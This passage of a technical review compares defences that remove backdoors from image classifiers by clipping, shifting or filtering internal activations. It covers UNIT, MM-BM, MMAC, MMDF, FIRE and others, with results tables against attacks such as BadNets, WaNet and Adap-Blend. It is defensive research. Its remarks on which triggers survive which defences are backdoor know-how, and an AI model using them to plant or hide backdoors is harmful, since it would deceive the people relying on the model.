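Ten doublings in a row multiply the weight $\alpha$ by 1,024, and it then takes ten halvings to return to its starting value. The optimisation can therefore keep lowering the bounds for several steps after accuracy has dropped too far, so UNIT returns the tightest acceptable bounds it has found instead of the last ones.

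UNIT's pseudocode never checks the starting bounds against the accuracy limit. On the DFST network, uniform clipping at 3.5 standard deviations lowered accuracy by more than 2 points, so starting at 4 could come close to the limit or exceed it. If accuracy recovered only when the sum of the bounds rose above its starting value, UNIT would return the starting bounds instead of the improved ones. An implementation could avoid this by measuring accuracy before the first step and starting with looser bounds if necessary.

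A 2-point limit on 500 validation images allows a net loss of ten correct answers, but the loss can be larger on other images. The BadNets network in the study lost 2.34 points on the test set, from 94.82% to 92.48%.

The code that Cheng and colleagues released defaults to 300 tightening steps and accepts an accuracy loss of 3 points, whereas the paper gives 50 steps and 2 points. Running the code with its default settings may therefore not exactly reproduce the paper's results. The code also processes images in batches of 128, whereas the pseudocode calculates a single loss over all the images used for optimisation.

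The meaning of "step" affects how far the bounds can move. Adam typically changes each number by about the learning rate per update, here 0.001. If a step is one update, 50 steps can lower a bound by only about 0.05, which would take the example from 2.2 to 2.15. If a step is a full pass through 2,000 images in batches of 128, it contains 16 updates, and 50 steps can lower the bound by about 0.8. In one reported test, on a blended trigger, 10 steps worked nearly as well as 50, so the starting bounds may already provide much of the protection against some attacks.

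UNIT's starting bounds don't seem to be enough against DFST, since even tighter uniform clipping, at 3.5 standard deviations, left an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. Cheng and colleagues reported an ASR of 4.02% with 91.64% clean accuracy after optimising the bounds. Uniform clipping reached a similar ASR only when accuracy had fallen to 40%. Unless uniform clipping did unusually badly on this network, setting a separate bound for each neuron accounts for most of that difference.

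The whole procedure took about 20 seconds on average, and clipping barely slows the network down. Classifying 10,000 images took 2.79 seconds before the repair and 2.86 seconds after, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs.

### Preserving the scores or the labels

UNIT and MM-BM both balance clean performance against a penalty on high bounds, but they measure clean performance differently. MM-BM penalises any change to a logit, even if the network still predicts the correct class with high confidence. UNIT uses cross-entropy, which depends on how far the correct class's logit is above the others, so the loss can stay low despite large logit changes if that margin remains large.

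Suppose clipping lowers the correct class's logit by 4 on two clean images and leaves the other logits unchanged. Before clipping, the correct class led the runner-up by 7 on the first image and by 1 on the second. If all other classes have negligible probability, the cross-entropy rises from about 0.001 to 0.05 on the first image and from 0.3 to 3.0 on the second, where the network now chooses the wrong class. With ten classes, MM-BM's first term rises by 4² / 10 = 1.6 on both images.

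UNIT can therefore reduce excess confidence with little downside. This could help against a backdoor, which also depends on neurons that can raise the target logit very high. MM-BM is more likely to preserve those high logits if they also occur on clean images, but it also preserves more of the network's original behaviour, including its confidence and its mistakes. This would matter to a user who relies on the probabilities as well as the predicted class.

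UNIT is at greater risk of the overfitting that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid, because its loss uses the labels and it can have far more bounds to learn. In the usual ResNet-18 for images of this size, a separate bound at every position of every feature map would mean about 557,000 bounds, compared with 256 for MM-BM. UNIT has ten times as many clean images in these experiments and checks accuracy on images that it doesn't use for optimisation, which should limit overfitting.

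MM-BM and UNIT also penalize the bounds differently. MM-BM takes the Euclidean norm of each layer's bounds and sums these norms across layers, so the gradient is strongest for the highest bounds in a layer and weakens as a bound approaches zero. UNIT's penalty has the same gradient for every positive bound, so it can push a neuron's bound all the way to zero if the neuron isn't needed to classify clean inputs. For a ReLU neuron, a bound of zero is the same as pruning. Adam also rescales the updates, so the penalty's gradient alone doesn't determine how fast each bound falls.

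No direct comparison shows which loss works better. Cheng and colleagues didn't test MM-BM, and the published experiments on the two methods used different numbers of clean images and clipped different layers, so their results don't isolate the effect of the loss. Unlike MMAC, neither loss limits the margin itself.

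## Limiting confidence, correcting distributions and running two networks

Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping (MMAC) chooses its bounds by limiting the margin by which any class's score can exceed the others'. MM-BM and UNIT penalise high bounds directly, which still permits any combination of activations below them, such as the many small increases that the chessboard probably causes. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise the margin, which reflects the activations' combined effect.

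MMAC's loss keeps the first term of MM-BM's and replaces the second:

$$L = \frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{c}\big[\bar{g}_c(x; B) - g_c(x)\big]^2 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\bar{g}_c(x_{jc}; B) - \max_{k \neq c}\bar{g}_k(x_{jc}; B)\Big].$$

In the new term, $x_{jc}$ is an artificial image that gives class $c$ the largest margin a search could find, and $J$ is the number of searches per class. The loss is low when clean images keep their logits and the artificial images don't produce large margins. The loss covers every class, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class or anything about the trigger.

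### Searching for extreme inputs

The bounds determine which inputs have the largest margins, and those inputs determine how the bounds should change. MMAC therefore alternates between the two.

1. Start from images of random pixels. In the CIFAR-10 experiments there were 50 for each class, or 500 in all.
2. Hold the bounds fixed and adjust the pixels by gradient ascent, so that each image increases the margin of its assigned class.
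3. Hold those images fixed and adjust the bounds by gradient descent on the loss.
4. Measure accuracy on the clean set and raise or lower $\lambda$, as MM-BM does.
5. After several updates of the bounds, search for new images, because the old ones may no longer have the largest margins.

In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation*, Wang and colleagues stop when the loss changes by less than 0.0001 between iterations, or after 300 iterations. They run many searches per class because gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, and because a backdoor may cause several regions of high margin.

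MMAC starts its bounds at about 1, whereas MM-BM starts them at about 100. The low start is probably important because MMAC's margin term only affects a bound if an artificial image reaches it, while MM-BM's penalty pushes every bound down. A bound that no artificial or clean image reaches would stay where it started, and at 100 it would offer no protection. Wang and colleagues also suggest starting each bound at the neuron's highest clean activation.

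A neuron that has reached its bound stops responding to small increases in its input. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why limiting the margin could stop a backdoor. Clipping can weaken the trigger's effect on the logits until the $2\tau$ inequality no longer holds, while clean images keep roughly their original scores. Their argument has the same limits as the inequality and also assumes that the optimisation has preserved the clean logits.

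The searches make MMAC slow. It took about 274 seconds to repair a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 25 seconds for MM-BM. Repairing a ResNet-32 with MMAC took 261 seconds, about a sixth of the 1,518 seconds it took to train that network from scratch on the same kind of graphics card. For a network this small, the lack of training data is a bigger obstacle to retraining than the computing time.

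### Comparing the original and clipped networks

Clipping can reduce the target class's lead without eliminating it. The Maximum-Margin Defense Framework, or MMDF, makes use of such partial repairs by running the original network and the MMAC version on every input. If $c^*$ is the class that the original network chooses, MMDF calculates how much clipping reduces that class's margin:

$$S(x) = \Big[g_{c^*}(x) - \max_{k \neq c^*} g_k(x)\Big] - \Big[\bar{g}_{c^*}(x; B) - \max_{k \neq c^*} \bar{g}_k(x; B)\Big].$$

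The defender calculates $S$ for the clean images and fits a normal distribution to the values. MMDF flags a new input if its $S$ is more than about 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of 0.005 under that distribution. An unflagged input keeps the original network's label. For a flagged input, MMDF uses the clipped network's highest-scoring class other than $c^*$, although the defender could also reject the input.

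Suppose that clipping lowers the margin of clean signs by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the threshold is about 3.1. For a stop sign with a trigger, the original network gives "speed limit" a logit of 12 and "stop" a logit of 4. Clipping reduces the first to 6 and leaves the second at 4, so MMAC alone would still output "speed limit". But the margin has fallen from 8 to 2, and this drop of 6 exceeds the threshold, so MMDF flags the sign, rules out "speed limit" and outputs "stop".

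Under the same rule, if MMDF flags a clean image that the original network classified correctly, it always mislabels the image. Flagging clean images at the nominal rate of 0.5% would lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point, but on networks without a backdoor, MMDF lowered accuracy from 91.41% to 88.99%. Only flagged images can change their label, so it must have flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, nearly five times the nominal rate. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the curve.

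Their two papers also describe the flagging rule slightly differently. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation* adds that MMDF flags any input on which the two networks disagree, even if the margin hasn't fallen abnormally.

### How the three clipping methods compare

Wang and colleagues tested MM-BM, MMAC and MMDF against six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 50 clean images per class. The table gives the average attack success rate, followed by recovered accuracy, both in per cent.

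| Trigger or attack | No repair | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.26 / 0.59 | 81.77 / 14.19 | 26.19 / 52.12 | 0.45 / 67.35 |
| BadNets patch | 99.41 / 0.57 | 1.49 / 86.53 | 2.21 / 83.57 | 0.09 / 86.01 |
| Blended patch | 95.08 / 4.67 | 3.45 / 86.92 | 4.00 / 85.18 | 1.24 / 86.92 |
| WaNet (warping) | 96.25 / 3.48 | 9.85 / 78.23 | 4.24 / 84.20 | 2.66 / 85.02 |
| Input-specific | 94.26 / 5.50 | 1.57 / 79.75 | 1.70 / 81.86 | 3.37 / 80.81 |
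| Clean-label | 94.13 / 5.72 | 1.79 / 85.79 | 1.74 / 85.76 | 0.01 / 86.81 |

Limiting the margin helped most against the chessboard, the attack that MM-BM failed to stop. It also helped against WaNet. MMAC did slightly worse than MM-BM against both kinds of patch, and it lowered accuracy more on networks without a backdoor, to 87.47% compared with 88.70% for MM-BM. Its optimisation also takes eleven times as long, so a defender who expected only patches would have little reason to use it.

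After MMAC, the chessboard attack's success rate varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 36.49 percentage points, so clipping must have worked well on some networks and largely failed on others. With only one source class, the attack still succeeded 57.96% of the time after MMAC, with a standard deviation of 39.91 points. MMDF reduced this success rate to 4.56%, with a recovered accuracy of 63.83%. These results come from five networks per setting.

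The second network doesn't always help. When MMDF misses a triggered image, it returns the original network's label, even if the clipped network would have classified the image correctly. This is probably why the input-specific attack succeeded more often against MMDF than against MMAC. The difference was larger in a test where the chessboard trigger shifted every class to the next one. The attack succeeded 2.42% of the time after MMAC and 9.95% after MMDF. On German traffic signs, the chessboard attack still succeeded 17.95% of the time with MMDF, only slightly less than the 19.12% with MMAC alone.

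MMAC can also add lower bounds on activations. Some networks use LeakyReLU instead of ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative value, so a trigger can drive activations unusually low as well as high. In one such network with a BadNets backdoor, clipping at both ends reduced the attack success rate from 99.98% to 4.77%, with a recovered accuracy of 75.73%. MMDF reduced the attack success rate to 0.01%, with a recovered accuracy of 78.44%.

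### Overfitting without an attacker

In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation*, Wang and colleagues adapt margin limiting to overfitting caused by unbalanced training data. MMAC's loss doesn't help here because its first term preserves the logits of clean images, which are part of the problem. Maximum-Margin Overfitting Mitigation (MMOM) replaces that term with cross-entropy, which rewards correct labels and lets the logits change.

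They trained a ResNet-32 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The network was 73.36% accurate on a balanced test set. After learning bounds from 50 images per class, MMOM raised this to 80.98%, whereas MMAC's loss function lowered it to 72.63%. A method that corrects for the imbalance during training reached 82.51%, but it requires control over training and knowledge of the class sizes.

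The margin penalty contributed little to that improvement. Accuracy was 80.09% without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$) and 80.80% at the best setting in the same comparison. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the bounds to a small, balanced set of labelled images. The penalty did shift some accuracy from the most common class to the rarest.

Clipping can't supply features that a network never learned. In one test on CIFAR-100, half of the 100 classes had only five training images each, and the network had zero accuracy on most of them. MMOM then lowered overall accuracy from 39.18% to 37.08%. On networks trained with balanced data, it lowered accuracy by no more than 0.23 percentage points.

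Because a defender may not know whether overconfidence comes from an attack or from poor training data, Wang and colleagues suggest that future work could run MMDF and MMOM in parallel. The two methods treat the original logits in opposite ways, so their labels would sometimes conflict, and the defender would need a rule for choosing which label to use.

### Shifting activations back to normal

A bound can only cut off the top of a neuron's range. In the earlier example of a hybrid neuron, clipping reduced an activation of 13 to 6, whereas subtracting 10 would restore the correct value of 3. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, do this by replacing each activation $a$ with

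$$h(a) = \max\left\{\min\left\{\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma},\; \omega\right\},\; \nu\right\}.$$

Here $\mu$ shifts the activation, $\sigma$ rescales it, and $\omega$ and $\nu$ are upper and lower bounds. Each neuron has its own four values.

To find these transformations, the defender needs estimates of the trigger and the target class. A separate detector supplies both. For each pair of classes, it searches for the smallest change that moves most clean images from one class to the other. A pair that needs a much smaller change than the others suggests a backdoor, and the change serves as an approximate trigger. The defender adds this trigger to clean images and records how often each neuron's activation falls into each of many narrow intervals. Gradient descent then adjusts the transformations until these frequencies match those of the same images without the trigger.

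Many networks already contain most of what is needed to correct distributions. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, subtracts a stored mean from each channel and divides by a stored standard deviation. Li and colleagues adjust these stored numbers and leave the trainable weights unchanged. A ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of these stored numbers and roughly 11 million trainable weights.

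The correction suits only images with the trigger. If a clean image gives the hybrid neuron an activation of 3, the correction would subtract 10 from that too. The defender therefore keeps the original network and accepts its answer unless that answer is the suspected target class. In that case, the defender runs the corrected network on the image and uses its answer instead. If there are several target classes, the defender needs a separate correction for each.

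Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified network with two classes and normally distributed data, that accuracy on triggered images rises steadily as the two distributions get closer. The proof assumes that the defender knows the triggered distribution, but in practice the result depends on how well the detector has reconstructed the trigger.

The correction, using 100 clean images per class, left an attack success rate of 3.95% and a recovered accuracy of 87.83% against a chessboard trigger of the same strength as in Wang and colleagues' tests. MMDF's recovered accuracy was 67.35% with half as many images. The comparison isn't direct, but it fits the idea that undoing a shift preserves more information than capping it. Against a BadNets patch, the correction reduced the success rate from 95.73% to 1.85% with ten clean images per class, and recovered accuracy was 88.07%.

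More complex patterns were harder to correct. For a Hello Kitty picture blended into the image, the attack success rate was 12.83% after the repair and recovered accuracy was 62.52%. For a pattern of faint stripes, the success rate fell to 1.58%, but the network assigned only 33.57% of triggered images to their source class.

Against the patch, the corrected network also wrongly flagged 13.9% of clean target-class images. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point because the target class makes up only a tenth of CIFAR-10. In a traffic system whose target class was "speed limit", a 14% error rate on real speed-limit signs could still be unacceptable.

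The journal successor, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the approach of transforming internal activations without changing the trainable weights. It too emphasises that the method works with few clean images, whereas fine-tuning depends more on the size of the clean set.

### Adding a filter for the suspected target

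A neural polarizer doesn't require the defender to reconstruct the trigger. In *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) insert one new layer into the backdoored network and train only that layer, keeping the original weights frozen. The new layer combines the channels at each position of a feature map; before training, it passes them through unchanged.

The training uses adversarial perturbations instead of the trigger. These are small changes to an image, calculated to make the network choose a particular wrong class. The new layer learns to keep the correct label with and without these changes. The first version of the method guesses the target separately for each clean image by taking the highest-scoring incorrect class.

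Zhu and colleagues tested how this guess affects the defense against an attack called Trojan. Training against the true target class removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, while training against a wrong class failed. With randomly chosen classes, the attack success rate rose and fell during training, so the result would depend on when the defender stopped.

The class-conditional version trains a filter for each possible target class, so it doesn't need to know the attack's target in advance. The unmodified network first classifies the image, and the predicted class determines which filter to apply in a second pass. If a trigger has worked, the predicted class is the attack's target, so the second pass uses the right filter. A clean image also goes through a filter, one trained to resist the image's correct class, so training must also preserve clean labels.

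The simplest design has a separate layer for each class, so its size grows with the number of classes. The other two use a single module that takes the class as an extra input. The best of the three uses the class to set the weight of each channel. With 5% of the training data, it reduced the average success rate of seven CIFAR-10 attacks to 0.46%, with 91.84% clean accuracy. With 0.1% of the data, or 50 images, the average success rate was 3.46% and clean accuracy was 88.88%. On German traffic signs with 5% of the data, none of the ten attacks succeeded more than 1% of the time.

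Zhu and colleagues don't include recovered accuracy among their three measures, so these results don't show how often the filter restores the source class. They prove that training against the perturbations limits the risk from a backdoor if the trigger is no larger than the perturbations, which can have a Euclidean length of up to 3 on CIFAR-10. The chessboard trigger would easily fit within that limit, but a 3-by-3 patch changes 27 colour values and could reach a length of about 5.2 if those values run from 0 to 1. The filter still reduced the success rate of the BadNets patch attack to 0.46%, so it can work in cases that the proof may not cover.

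### Subtracting the trigger at run time

FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair) learns its correction from the attacks. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) assume that a trigger shifts the activations of some layer in roughly the same direction for every image. They subtract the average shift $\hat{b}$ from that layer's activations $a$ and run the rest of the network as usual on $a - \hat{b}$.

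They first tested this idea with known triggers, using 100 images with and without the trigger to calculate $\hat{b}$. They tested seven attacks on each of three networks. When they corrected the most suitable layer, recovered accuracy was within 1 percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 cases. In the worst case, an input-specific attack on traffic signs, it was 13.41 points lower.

How well the correction worked at a given layer depended on the attack. For a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, correcting the output of the first convolutional layer recovered 92.97% of images, while correcting the last block of layers recovered only 50.55%. For WaNet, which warps images, correcting the first layer recovered 13.33% and correcting the second block recovered 89.69%. A blend adds a similar pattern to every image, but warping moves pixels differently depending on the image, so it makes sense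 that a consistent shift appears only later in the network.

In the realistic version, the defender doesn't know the trigger or the target class, but a separate detector must already have flagged the incoming images as triggered. FIRE also needs about 100 clean images. It averages two estimates of the shift:

- the difference between the average activations of flagged images and those of clean images
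- the difference between flagged images and copies with blurring and altered colours, which should damage the trigger more than the main object

FIRE updates both estimates with each flagged image. It then tries the layers from first to last and returns the first label that differs from the original prediction. That label may still be wrong, because an early layer could produce an incorrect class before FIRE reaches a later layer that would recover the source class.

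When only one image has been flagged, FIRE has very little data for estimating the shift. Subtracting its estimate leaves activations exactly halfway between the clean average and those of the altered copy, which removes much of the image's own content along with the trigger. As more images arrive, their individual content averages out of the estimate and the common shift remains.

Recovered accuracy against the BadNets patch on a CIFAR-10 ResNet rose from 22.56% for the first flagged image to 86.22% for the tenth. Across all 21 cases, recovered accuracy for the tenth image ranged from 42.32% to 88.67%. Three of the seven attacks on traffic signs became harder to correct between the first and tenth images, so more examples don't always improve the estimate.

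Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with ZIP, which uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. FIRE did better in 9 of the 21 cases on the first image and in all 21 by the tenth. It took about 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds or more. This speed would suit a vehicle reading traffic signs, but the vehicle might encounter only one sign with a trigger, and FIRE is least reliable on the first image.

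## Choosing the clean data, the layers and the accuracy to give up

A defender who clips activations has to choose which clean images to use, which layers to clip and how much accuracy to give up. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from UNIT, in which Cheng and colleagues repeated the repair, changing one setting at a time. They always used CIFAR-10 and mostly used a ResNet-18.

### How many clean images

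UNIT was tested against all 14 attacks using between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. Before the repair, clean accuracy averaged 94.26% and the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 98.39%. The second column of the table assumes UNIT's usual four-to-one split.

| Clean images | For optimising / validation | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Adap-Blend ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 4,000 / 1,000 | 91.94 | 2.95 | 18.39 |
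| 2,500 (5%) | 2,000 / 500 | 91.77 | 3.20 | 15.03 |
| 500 (1%) | 400 / 100 | 89.41 | 6.88 | 47.64 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 40 / 10 | 87.57 | 8.41 | 58.57 |

The paper prints an average ASR of 5.88% for 500 images, but its 14 results average 6.88%.

Much of the increase comes from Adap-Blend, an attack that makes the network represent clean and triggered images similarly. Without it, the average ASR rises only from 2.29% with 2,500 images to 4.55% with 50. But a defender can't assume the attack will be one of the other 13, and accuracy falls with or without Adap-Blend.

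With 50 images, some repairs clipped too much. The networks with reflection, WaNet and LIRA (which uses a second network to generate a faint trigger for each image) backdoors lost 10 to 12 points of clean accuracy, although the attacks then succeeded less than 4% of the time. Other repairs clipped the wrong activations. The network with the Instagram-filter backdoor lost 8 points, and the attack still succeeded 21.64% of the time. The Adap-Blend network lost nearly 7 points and kept most of its backdoor.

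One likely reason is that 40 images are too few to show what a neuron normally does. Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature that appears in 1% of images. The feature appears about 20 times in 2,000 images, but there is a 67% chance that it doesn't appear in 40. In that case UNIT starts the neuron's bound at zero, and the optimisation has nothing to gain from raising it, because the neuron is inactive on all 40 images and a higher bound wouldn't improve accuracy on them.

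A second problem is that ten validation images are too few to reliably reveal a moderate loss of accuracy. UNIT's 2-point limit allows ten net errors on 500 images but none on ten, where a single error lowers accuracy by 10 points. Even so, a network with 87.57% accuracy, the average after these repairs, would label all ten random images correctly about 27% of the time. UNIT could easily accept a network that had lost nearly 7 points.

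A defender with few images might do better with one bound per feature map, as in MM-BM and MMAC. A map with 32 by 32 positions gives 1,024 readings per image for its single bound, whereas UNIT sets a bound for each position and gets one reading per image for each. Wang and colleagues used five images per class, or 500 in all, to repair CIFAR-100 networks backdoored with a BadNets patch. MMAC reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3.97%, while clean accuracy fell only from 66.19% to 65.65%. UNIT lost almost 5 points of clean accuracy on average with the same number of images, but on a different dataset and against harder attacks, so the shared bounds may not explain the difference.

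### Where the images come from

Cheng and colleagues took their clean images from the training data. They argue that defenders can generally get clean images, even from the internet, but their tests of different set sizes don't include images from another source.

In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested other sources of clean data with several pruning, fine-tuning and filtering methods. They reserved 5% of CIFAR-10 before training the backdoored network, then compared those images with three substitutes: images with altered brightness, images from a generative model, and shrunken photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent, for a network with a BadNets backdoor. ANP is a pruning method, and the neural polarizer is the filter that Zhu and colleagues later adapted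 to each class.

| Clean images | ANP | Neural polarizer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved from CIFAR-10 | 89.03 / 1.28 | 87.85 / 0.20 | 88.72 / 1.90 |
| Altered brightness | 86.91 / 0.28 | 87.58 / 0.38 | 88.23 / 1.57 |
| Synthetic | 88.44 / 0.46 | 87.30 / 1.00 | 86.19 / 3.23 |
| From ImageNet | 82.74 / 0.00 | 84.33 / 0.11 | 76.42 / 1.67 |

The backdoor disappeared with every source, but fine-tuning on the ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy by another 12 points. The neural polarizer, which keeps the original weights frozen as clipping does, lost only 3.5 points. Wei and colleagues also tried clean images from the network's own training set. These preserved accuracy best but sometimes left more of the backdoor in place, for instance when used to fine-tune a network with a blended trigger.

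They didn't test clipping, which could fail in a way that these methods don't. In the earlier example of four neurons, UNIT's starting bound was 2.2, and the attack failed only with a bound below 1.875. If activations scale with brightness, clean images that are 20% brighter than the training images would raise the starting bound to 2.64 and let larger trigger activations through. Images that are 20% darker would lower it to 1.76, which would stop the attack but also clip more ordinary activations. UNIT would then adjust the bounds, but its validation images would have the wrong brightness too, so the accuracy check could miss the problem.

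Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration, which changes each substitute image slightly so that the backdoored network classifies it correctly with more confidence. With the ImageNet photographs, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.42% to 85.06%. The method might be less useful for clipping, because images that make the network more confident may also produce higher activations and therefore looser bounds.

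Two other defences worked with imperfect data. *REFINE* (2025) trains a network that transforms each image before classification. Using unlabelled images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but a different mix of images, it reduced the ASR of a BadNets attack from 100% to 1.40% and accuracy from 91.18% to 88.39%. *GARD* (2026) repairs CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When its 20,000 clean images included none from the target class, the ASR was 0.03%, compared with 0.82% for the full set, and accuracy fell by 1 point.

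That second result probably doesn't hold for clipping. If the clean set contains no birds, a neuron that responds only to birds looks unused, and UNIT would switch it off. In practice the defender also doesn't know the target class, and so needs images of every class.

A defender who has the training data but no trusted images could try to filter out the poisoned images. In *PAD-FT*, Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) kept a total of 2,500 images, choosing those in each class on which the backdoored network had the lowest loss. They used these images to learn bounds with MM-BM's loss. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned, clipping reduced the ASR of a BadNets attack from 93.79% to 28.13%. MM-BM with a trusted set reduced it to a similar 28.07%, but kept 87.33% clean accuracy, compared with 83.28% for the filtered set.

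Filtering becomes risky if the defender keeps too many images. In the full version of PAD-FT, which also fine-tunes the last layer, the ASR first fell as the filtered set grew and then rose again, probably because more poisoned images got through. A poisoned image makes the neuron's response to the trigger look normal, so the bound allows that response. Low loss doesn't prove that an image is clean, because a network can learn the trigger so well that it is very confident about poisoned images.

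### How much accuracy to give up

UNIT's main setting is a limit on how much accuracy the network may lose on the validation images. Cheng and colleagues varied this limit on a network with the Trojan backdoor, whose trigger is designed to strongly activate selected neurons.

| Permitted loss (percentage points) | Actual loss on test images | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 94.73 | 100.00 |
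| 0.01 | 0.65 | 94.08 | 4.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 93.89 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 92.38 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 6.37 | 88.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 10.52 | 84.21 | 1.12 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the strictest limit. On 500 validation images, the smallest possible loss of accuracy is 0.2 points, so limits of 0.01 and 0.1 both allow no net increase in errors. The small differences between those two rows must come from something else, such as random variation between runs.

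Raising the limit from 2 to 5 points lowered the ASR by 0.77 points and accuracy by another 4.02. If every error counts equally, that trade is worthwhile only when images with the trigger outnumber clean ones by more than five to one. This ratio holds only if the network correctly labels every image it no longer assigns to the target class. A defender might accept the trade even at a lower ratio if one successful attack could cause a crash. But a trigger built to produce high activations is an easy case for clipping, and a subtler attack may need a looser limit.

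The actual loss exceeded the limit in every row. With the default limit of 2 points, 11 of the 14 backdoored networks in the main experiment lost more than 2 points on the test set, and the average loss was 2.49. UNIT keeps the tightest bounds that pass, which favours bounds that happen to do well on those 500 images. If the network was trained on those images, it is probably more confident about them than about new ones, so clipping changes fewer of their labels. A defender who needs to lose no more than 2 points should set the limit below 2.

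Cheng and colleagues also repaired six networks that had no backdoor.

| Network | Trained on | Loss (points) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2.83 | 95.08 | 92.25 |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 1.95 | 91.88 | 89.93 |
| PreAct-ResNet-34 | German traffic signs | 1.91 | 97.12 | 95.21 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 1.71 | 74.78 | 73.07 |
| WideResNet | STL-10 | 0.36 | 69.81 | 69.45 |
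| MobileNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.32 | 67.74 | 67.42 |

The clean ResNet-18 lost more accuracy than the average backdoored one, so most of the loss seems to come from the clipping itself, whether or not the network has a backdoor. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) recommends measuring this loss directly by training a twin of the backdoored network on essentially clean data and giving it the same repair. It tested eight defences this way, none of them a clipping method. Seven lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth usually destroyed the twin. The loss also depended on the amount of clean data. Fine-Pruning, for example, lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the data and by 0.28 with all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different amounts of clean data.

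### Which layers to clip

Cheng and colleagues tried clipping only the first two or the last two layers against six of the 14 attacks. They also tested setting excessive activations to zero throughout the network, the alternative discussed earlier for hybrid neurons. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Attack | No repair | Clip all layers | Clip first two | Clip last two | Zero in all layers |
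|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 0.78 | 3.19 | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Trojan | 100.00 | 2.17 | 5.29 | 2.48 | 4.67 |
| Reflection | 99.33 | 6.63 | 74.80 | 7.95 | 23.89 |
| Instagram filter | 99.59 | 4.98 | 78.40 | 7.17 | 12.03 |
| DFST | 99.77 | 4.02 | 76.58 | 34.76 | 8.62 |
| Adap-Blend | 82.80 | 15.03 | 78.69 | 57.76 | 39.93 |
| Average of these six | 96.92 | 5.60 | 52.83 | 18.59 | 15.19 |

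The paper's 3.20% average for clipping all layers covers all 14 attacks, while the other averages cover only these six. On the same six, clipping all layers is still clearly better than the alternatives, but by less than the difference between the published averages.

Clipping either end of the network nearly stops BadNets and Trojan, which are weaker attacks. Clipping the first two layers reduces accuracy less: the BadNets network was 92.88% accurate afterwards, compared with 90.74% after clipping the last two. Clipping the early layers barely affects backdoors triggered by reflections or Instagram filters, but clipping the last two layers stops most of them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network recognises simple patterns early and complex ones later.

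DFST and Adap-Blend are the two attacks that need clipping in every layer. Clipping only the last two layers left DFST's success rate more than eight times as high as clipping every layer did. By those last layers, the trigger may already produce activations that resemble those of ordinary target-class images, so the bounds couldn't separate them. Clipping every layer can weaken the trigger's signal a little in each one.

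The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so clipping every layer is safer. Doing so loses little extra accuracy, since average clean accuracy over the six attacks was 91.70% with every layer clipped, compared with 92.01% with only the first two clipped and 90.81% with only the last two.

### Networks that don't use ReLU

Cheng and colleagues also trained BadNets networks with seven activation functions other than ReLU and repaired them with UNIT's upper bounds. Before repair, the ASR was at least 99.8% for every network. Afterwards, it was below 1.6% for ReLU and five of the others, but 5.31% for sigmoid and 6.03% for tanh. Those two networks also each lost 2.81 points of accuracy. The paper's text incorrectly gives the ASR after repair as below 1.6% in all cases.

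Sigmoid outputs always lie between 0 and 1, and tanh outputs between −1 and 1, so a trigger can't push these neurons far above their normal range. The attacks still worked almost perfectly. A backdoor therefore doesn't need activations without an upper limit, though it may be harder to remove by clipping when activations have one. The trigger could also work by lowering activations, which an upper bound can't correct.

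A lower bound would limit such drops, and Wang and colleagues used one in their LeakyReLU experiment. MMAC with both bounds lowered clean accuracy from 91.96% to 87.16% and left an ASR of 4.77%. In a separate LeakyReLU experiment, UNIT used only upper bounds, reduced the ASR to 0.96% and lost 2.15 points of clean accuracy. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the lower bound helped. A lower bound might be more useful for tanh, whose outputs are often negative, but neither team tested that.

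### Running time

Larger networks take only slightly longer to repair. UNIT needed about a minute for a ResNet-101, which has several times as many layers as a ResNet-18. The repair cut the ASR to below 2% and lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Clipping only selected layers, such as one in each block, took 25% less time and still worked, but the full procedure is so quick that there is little reason to give up the protection of clipping every layer.

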